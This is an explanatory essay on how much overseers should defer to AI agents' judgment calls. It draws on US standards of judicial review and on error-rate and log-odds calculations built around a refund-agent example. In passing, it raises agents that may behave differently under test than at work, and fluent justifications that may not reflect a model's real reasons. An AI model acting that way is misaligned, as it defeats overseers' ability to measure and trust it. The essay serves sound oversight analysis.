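# How much overseers should defer to an AI's judgment calls

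## Standards of review and why they matter for AI agents

A standard of review sets what a reviewer must find before overturning someone else's decision. Appeals courts developed these standards because they review rulings by trial judges and government agencies and cannot retry every case. Organisations that hand decisions to AI agents now face much the same problem. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools such as databases, email and payment systems to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Someone still checks some of its decisions and needs a rule for when to step in.

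Suppose an online shop gives an agent 1,000 refund requests. The shop's policy grants refunds within 30 days of delivery, excludes gift cards, and allows later refunds "where the circumstances make it fair". About 700 of the requests can be decided from a date and a receipt, and the other 300 need judgment. In one of those, a customer asks for a refund on a $200 coffee machine 41 days after delivery, because she spent three weeks in hospital and opened the box late. The agent reads the hospital's letter and refunds half the price. The supervisor who checks the file would have refunded all of it.

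Whether she gets the other $100 depends on the standard of review. Under full re-decision, the supervisor decides the matter afresh and pays it. Under clear-error review, the supervisor may step in only if firmly convinced that the agent was wrong, and probably leaves the half refund alone, since this supervisor would prefer a full refund but isn't firmly convinced that half was wrong. Under reasonableness review, the supervisor asks whether a competent refunds clerk could have chosen to pay half, and is even more likely to leave the decision alone. Under good-faith review, the supervisor asks only whether the agent was honest, informed, free of conflicting aims and within its authority, and doesn't consider the amount.

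The half refund is a judgment call, a decision for which the instructions leave several permissible options and no mechanical test determines which is best. The supervisor is the overseer, the person or AI system with authority to approve, reject or replace the agent's decision. Deference means letting a decision stand even though the overseer might have decided otherwise. If the agent handles the same request differently, the standards lead to different results on other points.

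| What the agent did | Full re-decision | Clear-error review | Reasonableness review | Good-faith review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid half, where the overseer prefers a full refund | Overturn | Uphold | Uphold | Uphold |
| Refused, after reading the hospital letter and giving it little weight | Overturn | Overturn if firmly convinced | Probably uphold | Uphold |
| Refused because the customer's email was rude | Overturn | Overturn | Overturn | Uphold if the agent honestly thought this fair |
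| Refused without opening the hospital letter | Overturn | Overturn if clearly wrong on the full file | Overturn | Overturn |
| Refunded a gift card | Overturn | Overturn | Overturn | Overturn |

Re-deciding the 300 judgment calls at five minutes a file takes 25 hours, which a shop might accept. But an overseer may have no practical way to redo a long safety analysis or a large change to a program, so someone has to decide how much of that work the overseer will take on trust. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided.

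### The legal standards, from strictest to loosest

In *de novo* review, an appeals court decides a question afresh and gives the earlier answer no weight. American appeals courts ordinarily review questions of law this way, as Justice Ginsburg noted in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017), citing *Highmark v. Allcare* (2014).

Clear-error review comes from Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which bars an appeals court from setting aside a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are "clearly erroneous". The standard case is *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). A city in North Carolina was hiring a recreation director. The four men on the selection committee voted for a man with a new degree in physical education, and the one woman voted for a female schoolteacher, who sued for sex discrimination. The trial judge thought the job covered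 activities of all kinds and found the teacher better qualified. The appeals court read the same record, took the job to be mainly about athletics, and found the man better qualified. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court because it could not say that either reading was illogical or implausible, so the trial judge's reading stood. To overturn a finding, a reviewer needs a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed", and another plausible reading is not enough. The appeals judges had named the right test but then weighed the evidence afresh, a mistake that any overseer with a strong opinion could easily make.

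Reasonableness review has two main legal forms. When the decision belongs to a trial judge, appeals courts look for an "abuse of discretion". In *McLane*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, had demanded the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of workers who had taken a company's physical test. The trial judge thought the information irrelevant and refused to enforce the demand. The appeals court decided the point afresh and disagreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back with instructions to look only for abuse of discretion. A court-appointed lawyer had argued that the trial judge had no real discretion to protect, since the demand was either legally sufficient or it was not. The Court answered that judges also use this standard for a practical reason, which is that the trial judge is better placed to make some decisions.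 Deference can therefore make sense even where a right answer exists. But a judge who relies on a mistaken view of the law automatically abuses that discretion, and the agent that refunds a gift card is in the same position.

When a decision belongs to a government agency, courts review it under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. They set aside agency choices that are "arbitrary" or "capricious" and formal findings of fact that lack "substantial evidence". The U.S. Supreme Court described these provisions as mandating deferential review in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In the best-known application, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court rejected a regulator's withdrawal of a car-safety rule because the regulator had never explained why it would not simply require airbags, so the justices did not have to decide whether airbags were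 a good idea.

These labels affect people such as asylum applicants, whose appeals may require a court to judge whether agreed facts amount to persecution. Until March 2026, six federal appeals courts decided that question *de novo* and five deferred to the immigration authorities, according to Valdez (2026), *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access*. Two applicants with identical histories could face different tests because they lived in different states. In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, the Supreme Court required every appeals court to defer. A court may now overturn such a ruling only if "any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary", a test the law firm Quarles quotes in *Supreme Court Clarifies Standard of Review for Asylum Persecution Determinations*.

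Good-faith review is looser still and is modeled on the business judgment rule of American company law. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court described the rule as a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. While the presumption holds, a judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. Directors lose the presumption if they stood to gain personally or did not inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the same court denied protection to directors who had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, knowing little about what it was worth. An AI agent would meet equivalent conditions if it had read the file, served only its principal's aims, reported honestly and stayed within its authority, though finding out whether it did is hard.

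Standards of review differ in the kinds of questions they suit, as well as in how much deference they give. Clear-error review suits questions with an answer in the evidence, such as whether the customer had used the coffee machine. Reasonableness review suits choices like the size of a partial refund, where an overseer would struggle to define a wrong answer. A single refund decision can involve both, along with an interpretation of the policy, and an overseer can apply a different standard to each part.

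### Why courts defer, and which reasons fit an AI agent

Courts choosing between strict and deferential review usually look at past practice and then ask who is better placed to decide. The most familiar reason to defer is expertise. Trial judges rule on the relevance of evidence constantly, and in *McLane* the U.S. Supreme Court treated that experience as a reason to defer to them. Justice Kagan made the same point about agencies in her *Loper Bright* dissent, using the example of when an "alpha amino acid polymer" counts as a protein under a public-health statute. The Food and Drug Administration employs scientists who can work that out, and she doubted that many judges would feel confident trying. Expertise is also a good reason to defer to an AI agent, provided someone has measured the agent's skill at the kind of decision in question. An overseer can rely on such measurements, whereas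 courts mostly infer expertise from a person's office.

Trial judges' closeness to the evidence is a reason to defer to them, but it applies poorly to AI agents. *Anderson* depended heavily on whether a committee member had seriously asked the male candidate how his wife felt about the job, or had only made a sarcastic remark. The trial judge heard her explain it, while the appeals judges had only a transcript, which doesn't record tone of voice. An agent that works from documents has no such advantage, since the overseer can open the same emails and read a log of every step. An agent that has read ten thousand pages does know something the overseer doesn't, but the overseer could catch up, so the obstacle is the time it would take.

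Saving reviewers' time and expense is a separate reason to defer. The Court in *Anderson* held that deference covers even findings that rest wholly on documents, where the trial judge has no better view than anyone else. It relied on the wording of Rule 52(a), which makes no exception for such findings, and on the skill trial judges gain from regularly finding facts. It added that a second full look would very likely improve accuracy only slightly while taking a huge amount of judges' time. The concern about time applies to human overseers of AI agents, who face far more decisions than any appeals court, but it weakens when the reviewer is another AI system that can read a file for a few cents. The claim about accuracy doesn't depend on the expense of review. The Court offered no figures for it, and whether a second look helps or harms depends on how often the original decision-maker and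 the reviewer each err.

Courts also value finality. In *Anderson*, the Court reasoned that parties who have already put their effort into persuading one judge shouldn't have to persuade three more, and that the trial should be the "main event". For an AI agent, the weight of finality depends on when the overseer reviews the decision. A customer who has received $100 and a closing email has some claim not to have the case reopened, but before the payment goes out, nobody has relied on the decision. Finality is therefore a reason for overseers to review early and only a weak reason for them to defer.

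One of Justice Kagan's reasons for deferring to agencies counts against deferring to an AI agent. Agencies answer to a president, who answers to voters, and she thought this made them better suited than judges to settle questions of policy. An AI agent answers to nobody outside the organisation that runs it. In the shop, the overseer or the overseer's employer has the claim to set policy.

### Where courts refuse to defer

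For forty years American courts deferred to agencies on some questions of law as well. The practice took its name from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute over the phrase "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency read it to mean a whole industrial plant, so a company could add a polluting machine without a new permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Under the Court's two-step test, judges first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question and, if it had, followed its answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one they would not have chosen.

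The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, with three justices dissenting. Chief Justice Roberts relied first on the Administrative Procedure Act, in which Congress told courts to decide "all relevant questions of law" and set no deferential standard for doing so. He also rejected the theory behind *Chevron*, that an ambiguity in a statute grants power to the agency. Legislators leave many ambiguities by accident. In his view, courts have special competence at resolving them and agencies do not, and deference is least appropriate on the scope of the agency's own power. The doctrine had also worked poorly. Judges never agreed on how ambiguous a statute had to be, exceptions had accumulated, and the Court itself had not deferred under *Chevron* since 2016.

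Justice Kagan replied that many of these gaps have no legal answer. Congress once ordered a "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in Grand Canyon National Park, and someone had to decide how many aircraft could fly over it, and when. She called that a policy trade-off and thought Congress would want the agency to make it. The majority agreed that Congress can delegate such choices, using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." A court then determines the limits of the agency's discretion and checks that its decision is reasoned and falls within them. The two sides disagree about the questions that Congress did not expressly assign to anyone.

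The shop's policy raises both kinds of question. The phrase "where the circumstances make it fair" explicitly gives the agent discretion. "Within 30 days of delivery" does not, but it leaves unclear whether the 30 days start when the courier leaves the parcel with a neighbour. On the majority's approach, the overseer answers that question independently, once for all 1,000 requests. One practical reason to do so is that a doubtful call on the coffee machine costs somebody $100, while a misreading of the delivery rule is repeated in every request it affects. Justice Kagan's approach is more appealing when the people who wrote the instructions can't be reached and the agent has seen more cases than anyone else. Even then, it would be odd to let an agent decide how far its own authority extends.

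An overseer can consider an agent's view without deferring to it. *Loper Bright* kept an older rule from *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), under which an agency's view carries weight according to how thorough and well reasoned it is and whether the agency has been consistent. Such a view has "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". An overseer who is redoing a decision in full can weigh the agent's explanation in the same way, although an overseer who reads the agent's answer first is no longer deciding entirely afresh.

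*Loper Bright* did not end deference on facts and policy. In May 2025 the Court held 8–0 that judges owe agencies substantial deference on environmental reviews, and that an appeals court had wrongly faulted a federal board for leaving other projects out of its study of a Utah railway, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the justices clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. The 2026 asylum ruling was also unanimous, but it rested on an earlier precedent that Congress had written into the immigration statute, according to Dallas (2026), in *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration dispute*. It therefore did not settle what *Loper Bright* means for mixed questions of law and fact in general, as Americans for Prosperity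 Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* (2026) points out. Because American law on deference is still changing, anyone borrowing from it should probably look to its reasons before its doctrines.

### What an overseer can do to an agent that a court cannot do to a judge

An overseer can measure much of an agent's reliability directly, while an appeals court, which can't put the same judge through the same trial twenty times, has to rely on indirect signs such as training, office and procedure. The overseer can run the agent on the coffee-machine request twenty times and see how often it pays half. If the answers scatter between nothing and $200, the overseer has little reason to defer to the one that happened to come first. The overseer can also change only the customer's name, or slip in requests whose right answer the shop already knows. These tests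 are a good guide only if the agent behaves the same way under test as it does at work.

Running many copies of an AI agent spreads its mistakes but can also make them easier to correct. A judge with an odd view of hospital letters affects one courtroom, while an agent with the same view applies it to every request in the country at once. A second copy brought in as reviewer may well share that view. But one correction to the instructions or the model can reach every copy at once, whereas a court of appeals has to correct judges case by case and rely on the others to read its opinions.

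The legal model fits AI agents worst on punishment. The business judgment rule can be lenient partly because shareholders can sue directors for disloyalty, boards can remove them, and their reputations affect their future job prospects. An agent has no savings or career to lose. Its operator can retrain it, narrow its permissions or switch it off, which limits future harm, but the prospect of these steps may not deter an agent as a lawsuit deters a director. The operator can still be sued or fined, and so has a motive to check the agent's decisions. Because fear of consequences is a weaker safeguard for an agent, good-faith review has to depend on evidence about how the agent decides.

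### Administrative agencies as a model

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, makes the fullest argument for borrowing from administrative law. He asks only when people who govern AI, in companies or in the state, should let AI systems make governance decisions for them, but the problem he describes applies to AI agents in general. Legislatures create agencies because they lack the knowledge to regulate drugs or air quality themselves, and courts lack it too. Agencies also drift from their purpose, because an industry captures them or because of internal pressures. Legislatures and courts therefore know less than the agencies they oversee and cannot be sure that the agencies share their goals. Caputo thinks people supervising advanced AI are in the same position, and that administrative law contains a century of attempts to deal with it.

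Caputo first draws from administrative law the view that delegation should be specific and limited. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must very clearly authorize the agency to decide any question of major importance. By analogy, Caputo suggests that humans, or AI systems under close human instruction, should set the thresholds for critical AI risks and the rules for autonomous AI in the military. Within such limits, he would delegate a good deal. An AI system might decide how a company allocates its red-teaming effort (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), as long as it explains the allocation and a human approves any very large shift. He would also have AI systems that make governance decisions take public comments, as agencies do before they issue rules, partly because the people affected know things that the decision-maker does not.

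A court that cannot tell whether an agency reached the right answer can still review its process by checking whether it considered the whole record and gave reasons. This is roughly what lawyers mean by "hard look" review. The reasons must be the ones the agency acted on, not better ones its lawyers thought of later. Caputo would ask the same of AI systems. But a language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any decision, so requiring it to give reasons does little good unless someone can test whether those reasons determined the decision. Caputo hopes that interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and monitoring of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers could give a firmer guarantee than courts ever get from human officials. He adds that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people. The paper argues by analogy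 and tests none of this by experiment.

Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and says that administrative law does not fit many of the problems AI governance faces. He also notes that both fields are changing quickly, and that the Supreme Court is reconsidering the foundations of administrative law. He leaves it to later work to provide decision rules for when to delegate. He does not discuss how bad decisions would come to the overseer's attention. Courts rely on companies and citizens with lawyers to bring them bad agency decisions. But the customer with the coffee machine will probably take her $100 and never complain, so nobody will apply any standard of review to files like hers unless the overseer samples them.

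## Working out whether review will reduce errors

Review can lower accuracy as well as raise it, because a reviewer can change right decisions as well as wrong ones. Whether review reduces errors overall depends on three rates. The error rate, e, is the share of decisions the agent gets wrong. The repair rate, r, is the share of those wrong decisions that review corrects. The corruption rate, c, is the share of right decisions that review makes wrong.

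After review, a fraction 1 − r of the agent's wrong decisions are still wrong, and a fraction c of its right decisions have become wrong. Adding the two gives the final error rate:

error rate after review = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)c

Review removes er errors and adds (1 − e)c new ones. It helps only when er is larger than (1 − e)c, which rearranges to:

c/r < e/(1 − e)

The right-hand side is the odds that the agent is wrong. If the agent errs on 10% of decisions, those odds are 1 to 9, so the corruption rate must be less than a ninth of the repair rate. A reviewer who repairs half the errors can spoil up to about 5.6% of the right decisions before review does net harm. If the agent errs on 1%, the same reviewer can spoil only about 0.5%, because there are fewer errors to repair and more right decisions to spoil.

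Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, uses the same accounting in a model of an analyst whose report passes through a chain of reviewers. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, apply it to counts of answers. The number correct after review equals the number correct before, plus the wrong answers repaired, minus the right answers spoiled. In their data, two language models had the same solo score, 803 right out of 1,000 on one multiple-choice test. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, of which 786 were right. One repaired 98 and spoiled 122, leaving 762 right. The other repaired 93 and spoiled 66, leaving 813 right. A reviewer's solo score is therefore a poor guide to whether its reviews will help.

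Several answers to a judgment call may be permissible, so someone first has to decide what "wrong" means. The shop could count a refund as wrong only if it falls outside the range the shop would accept. Or it could adapt a suggestion from the literature. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) proposes that where no correct answer exists, the answer that an infinitely large group of voters would choose by majority should be treated as correct. For the coffee machine, that would be the amount a majority of experienced refund clerks would pay after reading the whole file. The first definition gives the agent a lower error rate. It also makes many of the supervisor's changes harmless, because they replace one acceptable amount with another.

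### The refund example in numbers

The rates in this example are invented to show how the formula works on the shop's 1,000 refund requests. Full re-decision corrects 70% of the agent's errors and reverses 10% of its right decisions. Clear-error review corrects 45% and reverses 1%, because the supervisor steps in only when firmly convinced the agent is wrong. Good-faith review corrects 10%, mostly cases like the unopened hospital letter, and reverses no right decisions.

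| Standard of review | Repair rate | Corruption rate | Final errors if the agent errs on 1% | Final errors if it errs on 10% | Final errors if it errs on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| Full re-decision | 70% | 10% | 102 | 120 | 160 |
| Clear-error review | 45% | 1% | 15 | 64 | 172 |
| Good-faith review | 10% | 0% | 9 | 90 | 270 |

When the agent errs on 10% of requests, full re-decision leaves the shop worse off than no review, because the supervisor fixes 70 of the 100 errors but spoils 90 of the 900 right decisions. Clear-error review does best, fixing only 45 errors but spoiling just 9 right decisions. When the agent errs on 30% of requests, full re-decision does slightly better than clear-error review because there are more errors to fix. When it errs on 1%, even clear-error review adds more errors than it fixes. A looser standard of review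 lowers both the share of errors fixed and the share of right decisions spoiled, as Ali (2026) also notes in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, so the best choice depends on what the agent sends up for review.

One standard overtakes another at the point where their final error rates are equal. There, the odds that the agent is wrong equal the difference between the two corruption rates divided by the difference between the two repair rates. For full re-decision and clear-error review, those odds are 9/25, or an agent error rate of about 26%. For clear-error and good-faith review, they are 1/35, or an error rate of about 2.8%. With these rates, the shop should use good-faith review when the agent's error rate is below 2.8%, clear-error review from there to 26%, and full re-decision above that.

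Small changes in the rates move these thresholds a lot. If clear-error review corrupts 3% of right decisions instead of 1%, it beats good-faith review only when the AI's error rate is above 7.9%, and full re-decision overtakes it at about 22%. It is also optimistic to assume that good-faith review corrupts no right decisions, since a reviewer could mistake an honest decision for a careless one and throw out a right answer. An overseer needs to measure the rates on a sample of files with verified answers.

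Overseers who look only at the average error rate can also miss a better mix of review standards. Suppose the 10% error rate comes from 7 errors among the 700 routine requests and 93 among the 300 judgment calls, and the invented rates hold for both groups. Clear-error review of everything still leaves 64 errors, while good-faith review of the routine requests and full re-decision of the judgment calls leaves about 55.

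Overseers can misjudge the agent's error rate if they estimate it from the share of decisions they overturn. In the table's 10% column, clear-error review changes 54 decisions, rightly or wrongly, which makes the agent's error rate look little more than half what it is. Ye shows that agreement between the first and final decision is evidence of careful work only if the repair rate exceeds the corruption rate. Reviewers who approve everything, for example, agree equally often with careless and careful agents.

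### Full re-decision substitutes the reviewer's accuracy for the agent's

On a yes-or-no question, suppose a reviewer decides independently of the agent and is right with probability q. The reviewer repairs a wrong decision whenever the reviewer is right, so r = q, and corrupts a right one whenever the reviewer is wrong, so c = 1 − q. The formula becomes:

e(1 − q) + (1 − e)(1 − q) = 1 − q

When a supervisor decides every case again without relying on the agent's decision, the final error rate depends only on the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is right 88% of the time, 12% of the final decisions are wrong, however accurate the agent is. This kind of review therefore reduces errors only if the supervisor is more accurate than the agent. It also makes the agent's decisions redundant, because the supervisor would reach the same results without them.

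The supervisor in the refund table isn't independent in this sense, because they get 90% of files right when the agent got them right but only 70% when the agent got them wrong. This could be because some files are hard for everyone, or because reading the agent's answer influences the supervisor. Bui and Mai show that the main conclusion holds without independence. If the reviewer's answer is always final, the gain in accuracy is the agent's error rate minus the reviewer's. The reviewer's error rate must be measured under the same conditions as the actual reviews, including seeing the agent's answer if reviewers will see it.

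Repeating a weak review won't necessarily fix it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a language model repeatedly revises its own answer, and r and c stay constant, accuracy converges to r/(r + c), wherever it started. The remaining error rate, c/(r + c), is also the break-even point at which a single review neither helps nor harms. With the invented rates, repeated clear-error review takes an agent from 10% errors to 6.4%, then 4.5%, and on towards 2.2%. Repeated full re-decision settles at 12.5%, so an agent that started at 1% gets steadily worse.

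Yang and colleagues compared this prediction with five rounds of self-correction on eight models and eight sets of test questions, and it fitted closely. It is less likely to fit a supervisor who rereads files they have already passed. Most errors left after the first reading are ones the supervisor can't see, so the repair rate should fall with each round.

### When to overturn a single decision

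The formula describes a policy over many files, but a reviewer deciding a single file needs to know whether to use the agent's answer or their own. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, both answers were equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The agent is right 90% of the time. The reviewer, whose errors are independent of the agent's, reads the file and is 80% sure that the agent's answer is wrong.

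Since they disagree and there are only two answers, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the agent is right and the reviewer wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The odds favour the agent by 18 to 8, so the agent's answer is about 69% likely to be right. The reviewer should keep the agent's answer, despite having been 80% sure that it was wrong before considering the agent's record.

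In general, write a for the probability that the agent is right and s for the reviewer's confidence in the opposite answer. The reviewer should overturn only if s(1 − a) is greater than a(1 − s), or:

log[s/(1 − s)] > log[a/(1 − a)]

Each side is a log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so a reviewer should overturn it only when more than 90% sure. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99% sure. Courts use a similar test when they require a "definite and firm conviction" to find clear error, but the wording of that test stays the same however good the trial judge is.

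Logarithms are useful here because they let independent opinions be combined by addition. With more than two judges, the best rule weights each judge's vote by the log-odds that the judge is right and follows the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following either of the two experts alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because it follows the two experts when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

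With only two judges, the weighted vote is no more accurate than the better judge alone, because that judge outvotes the other whenever they disagree. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) works through this case. If the shop knows only that its agent is right 90% of the time and its supervisor 80%, the supervisor's verdicts should never change a decision.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the agent can still help if they know when they are likely to be right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the supervisor can recognise a quarter of the files as ones they get right 98% of the time. They are right on 74% of the rest, or 80% overall, while the agent is right on 90% of both groups. If the supervisor overturns decisions only in the first group, final accuracy is 92%, better than either achieves alone. The repair rate is only 24.5%, but the corruption rate is just 0.5%. This works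 only if the supervisor's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers held with 98% confidence are right about 98% of the time. If those answers were right only 85% of the time, the same policy would add errors.

In some jobs, no reviewer can ever be confident enough to overturn the agent's decision. Ye calls this limit the "copying frontier". If the strongest evidence a reviewer could find favours one answer by 9 to 1, a rational reviewer never overturns an agent that is right more than 90% of the time. Paying for such reviews won't reduce errors unless the reviewer gets better information, for instance by phoning the customer.

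The log-odds rule needs an adjustment when one answer is more likely from the start. Suppose only one late request in five deserves a refund, and the agent is right 90% of the time on both deserving and undeserving requests. When the agent grants a refund, the odds that it is right are only 9 to 4, so a reviewer should overturn the grant if the file alone makes them more than 69% confident that it is wrong. When the agent refuses, the odds that it is right are 36 to 1, so the reviewer needs more than 97% confidence to overturn the refusal.

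The overseer also has to estimate the agent's true accuracy. If the agent got 20 out of 20 test files right, a naive calculation from that raw success rate gives it infinite log-odds, so no reviewer could overturn it. Berend and Kontorovich show that no single rule is best for every set of true accuracies, and they analyse a Bayesian alternative that starts from a prior belief about each judge's accuracy. If every accuracy was equally likely beforehand, 20 successes out of 20 give an estimate of 21/22, or about 95%. A reviewer who is 97% sure could then overturn the agent.

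### Reviewers who see less than the agent

An overseer often has only a summary of a file that the agent read in full. *A Theory of Judicial Deference* (Baker and Kornhauser, 2015) models the equivalent problem in the courts. Each case depends on two facts, such as the text of a contract and the testimony of witnesses. The model represents each fact as a number between 0 and 1, and the appeals court wants the defendant held liable when the two add up to at least 1. The trial judge sees both numbers, but the appeals court sees only the first. Some trial judges are biased and give too much weight to the second fact.

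The appeals court commits in advance to a middle range of values for the visible fact. It upholds any decision within that range and imposes its own answer outside it. If the trial judge is certain to share the court's view of the law, the best range covers every case. Surprisingly, even if the judge is certain to ignore the visible fact, the range that minimises expected errors in the model runs from 0.25 to 0.75, so the court should defer to this judge in half of all cases.

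This is because a visible fact near 0.5 gives the appeals court almost no information, and a biased judge who has heard the witnesses does better than a guess. When the contract clearly favours one side, the missing testimony is less likely to matter and the judge's bias does more damage. The same reasoning applies to a supervisor reading summaries. If a summary leaves the answer open, the supervisor should usually accept the agent's decision or read the file. If it points strongly against the agent's decision, overturning is safer.

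### When errors and reviews have different costs

Some mistakes do more harm than others, and the log-odds rule can take this into account. If M is the loss from wrongly overturning a decision and L is the loss from wrongly letting it stand, the reviewer should overturn the decision only if the reviewer's log-odds exceed the agent's by more than log(M/L).

Suppose that wrongly refusing a refund costs a shop $600 in lost business, while wrongly paying one costs $200. The shop's agent is right 90% of the time. If the agent refuses a request, overturning the refusal risks $200 and leaving it in place risks $600, so the reviewer needs to be only 75% confident (odds of 3 to 1) to overturn it. If the agent pays and the reviewer wants to refuse, the reviewer needs to be about 96% confident (odds of 27 to 1). The shop should therefore be much more willing to overturn refusals than payments.

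Review takes time and money. If every error costs $100 and every review costs $2 in supervisor time, reviewing 1,000 requests costs $2,000. When the agent errs on 10% of those requests, clear-error review prevents 36 errors and saves $3,600. Clear-error review breaks even when the agent errs on about 2.2% of requests if the supervisor's time is ignored, and 6.5% if it is included.

The same calculation can decide which individual files to review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for data that software reads from financial documents. Review lowers the expected loss only when the chance that an item is already correct is below:

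1 − (error rate after review) − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error)

If reviewers still get 5% wrong and a review costs $2, the threshold is 93% for a $100 mistake and 85% for a $20 one. For a $2 mistake, the threshold falls below zero, so no review is worth the money. Using the same confidence cut-off for every decision is therefore usually wasteful. The rule applies when reviewers are equally likely to err whether or not the software was right, as when an independent reviewer decides each item from scratch. If reviewers err more often on items the software got wrong, the shop needs separate rates for how often they correct wrong answers and how often they change right answers to wrong ones.

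### When the agent and the reviewer make the same mistakes

The log-odds rule assumes that the agent and the reviewer err independently. If they tend to fail on the same files, the reviewer catches fewer of the agent's errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of questions, and when they agree they are right almost 99% of the time. If both are wrong on 8%, they are right only about 92% of the time when they agree, barely better than the agent's 90% alone.

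The effect of overlap depends on the standard of review. Bui and Mai show that overlap makes no difference when the reviewer's answer always stands, provided the reviewer's own error rate stays the same, because it removes as many chances to introduce errors as chances to fix them. Overlap matters a lot when the reviewer overturns selectively. Suppose the reviewer's view prevails in 60% of disagreements where the reviewer is right and 10% where the reviewer is wrong. Review then cuts the errors in 1,000 files from 100 to 55 if errors are independent, but only to 90 with the 8% overlap.

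AI models' errors overlap heavily. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation is higher between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. An overseer who replaces an AI reviewer with a stronger one may therefore gain less than the new reviewer's test scores suggest.

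However, a model reviewing its own work isn't necessarily lenient. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a pilot on 100 olympiad mathematics problems in which a model rejected 35% of its own correct answers, while a reviewer from another model family rejected 2% of them. The overseer has to measure how often review corrupts correct answers, as well as how often it misses errors, even when the reviewer is a copy of the agent.

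Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting a group of reviewers into blocs whose members think alike, finding each bloc's verdict, and weighting that verdict by the bloc's accuracy, as if the bloc were one judge. Three copies of one model would then count as a single reviewer, even if all three agreed.

### Whether an agent's verdict should replace the overseer's reasons

Philosophers disagree about how to treat the word of someone who knows more. On one view, associated with Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, an authority's verdict preempts, or replaces, one's own reasons, so a patient should adopt a good doctor's diagnosis without averaging it with a private hunch. On the total-evidence view, defended by Jennifer Lackey among others, the verdict is a weighty reason to add to the ones a person already has. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the dispute to AI systems that outperform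 human experts and argues for the total-evidence view.

The main argument for preemption is that if a system has a better track record than its user, the user will be right most often by always following it. The two-judge calculation supports this when the user can add only a judgment that is less accurate on average.

Lange raises three objections, each of which he thinks is stronger for AI than for human experts. Authorities can miss something a layperson knows, and users may assume that an AI with a good record has already considered it. People who have learned to trust a bad authority may no longer be able to tell that it is bad, a problem he takes from Lackey. And if a doctor replaces her own reasons with an opaque system's verdict, she may have no reasons left to help her understand the diagnosis.

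The log-odds rule expresses the total-evidence view. The agent's verdict and the reviewer's evidence both count, and the reviewer's evidence can outweigh the verdict if it is strong enough. When that evidence can never outweigh the agent's record, the rule gives the same results as preemption. The two views differ when the reviewer has information that the agent lacked. For example, a supervisor who knows that the courier was on strike that week should use this information under the total-evidence view but ignore it under preemption.

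Preemption does make sense for evidence that both the agent and the supervisor have seen. If the agent has already read and weighed the hospital letter, the supervisor shouldn't treat the same letter as a new reason to disagree. The log-odds rule would count it twice, because the two opinions aren't independent. The supervisor's reading of the letter is still useful if the agent probably misread it.

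Lange recommends that a user defer to a proven system unless the question falls outside its tested domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. The log-odds rule would weigh how strong each exception is. An equally reliable authority that disagrees would bring the odds back to even, while a minor piece of new evidence might not change whether the user should defer.

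Defenders of preemption could reply that people are bad at this weighing and will overrule a better judge too often. An overseer can test this by measuring the corruption rate. If supervisors who weigh their own reasons introduce more errors than they correct, the shop should tell them to accept the agent's answers, even if it thinks the total-evidence view is correct in principle.

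## What happens when people overrule algorithms

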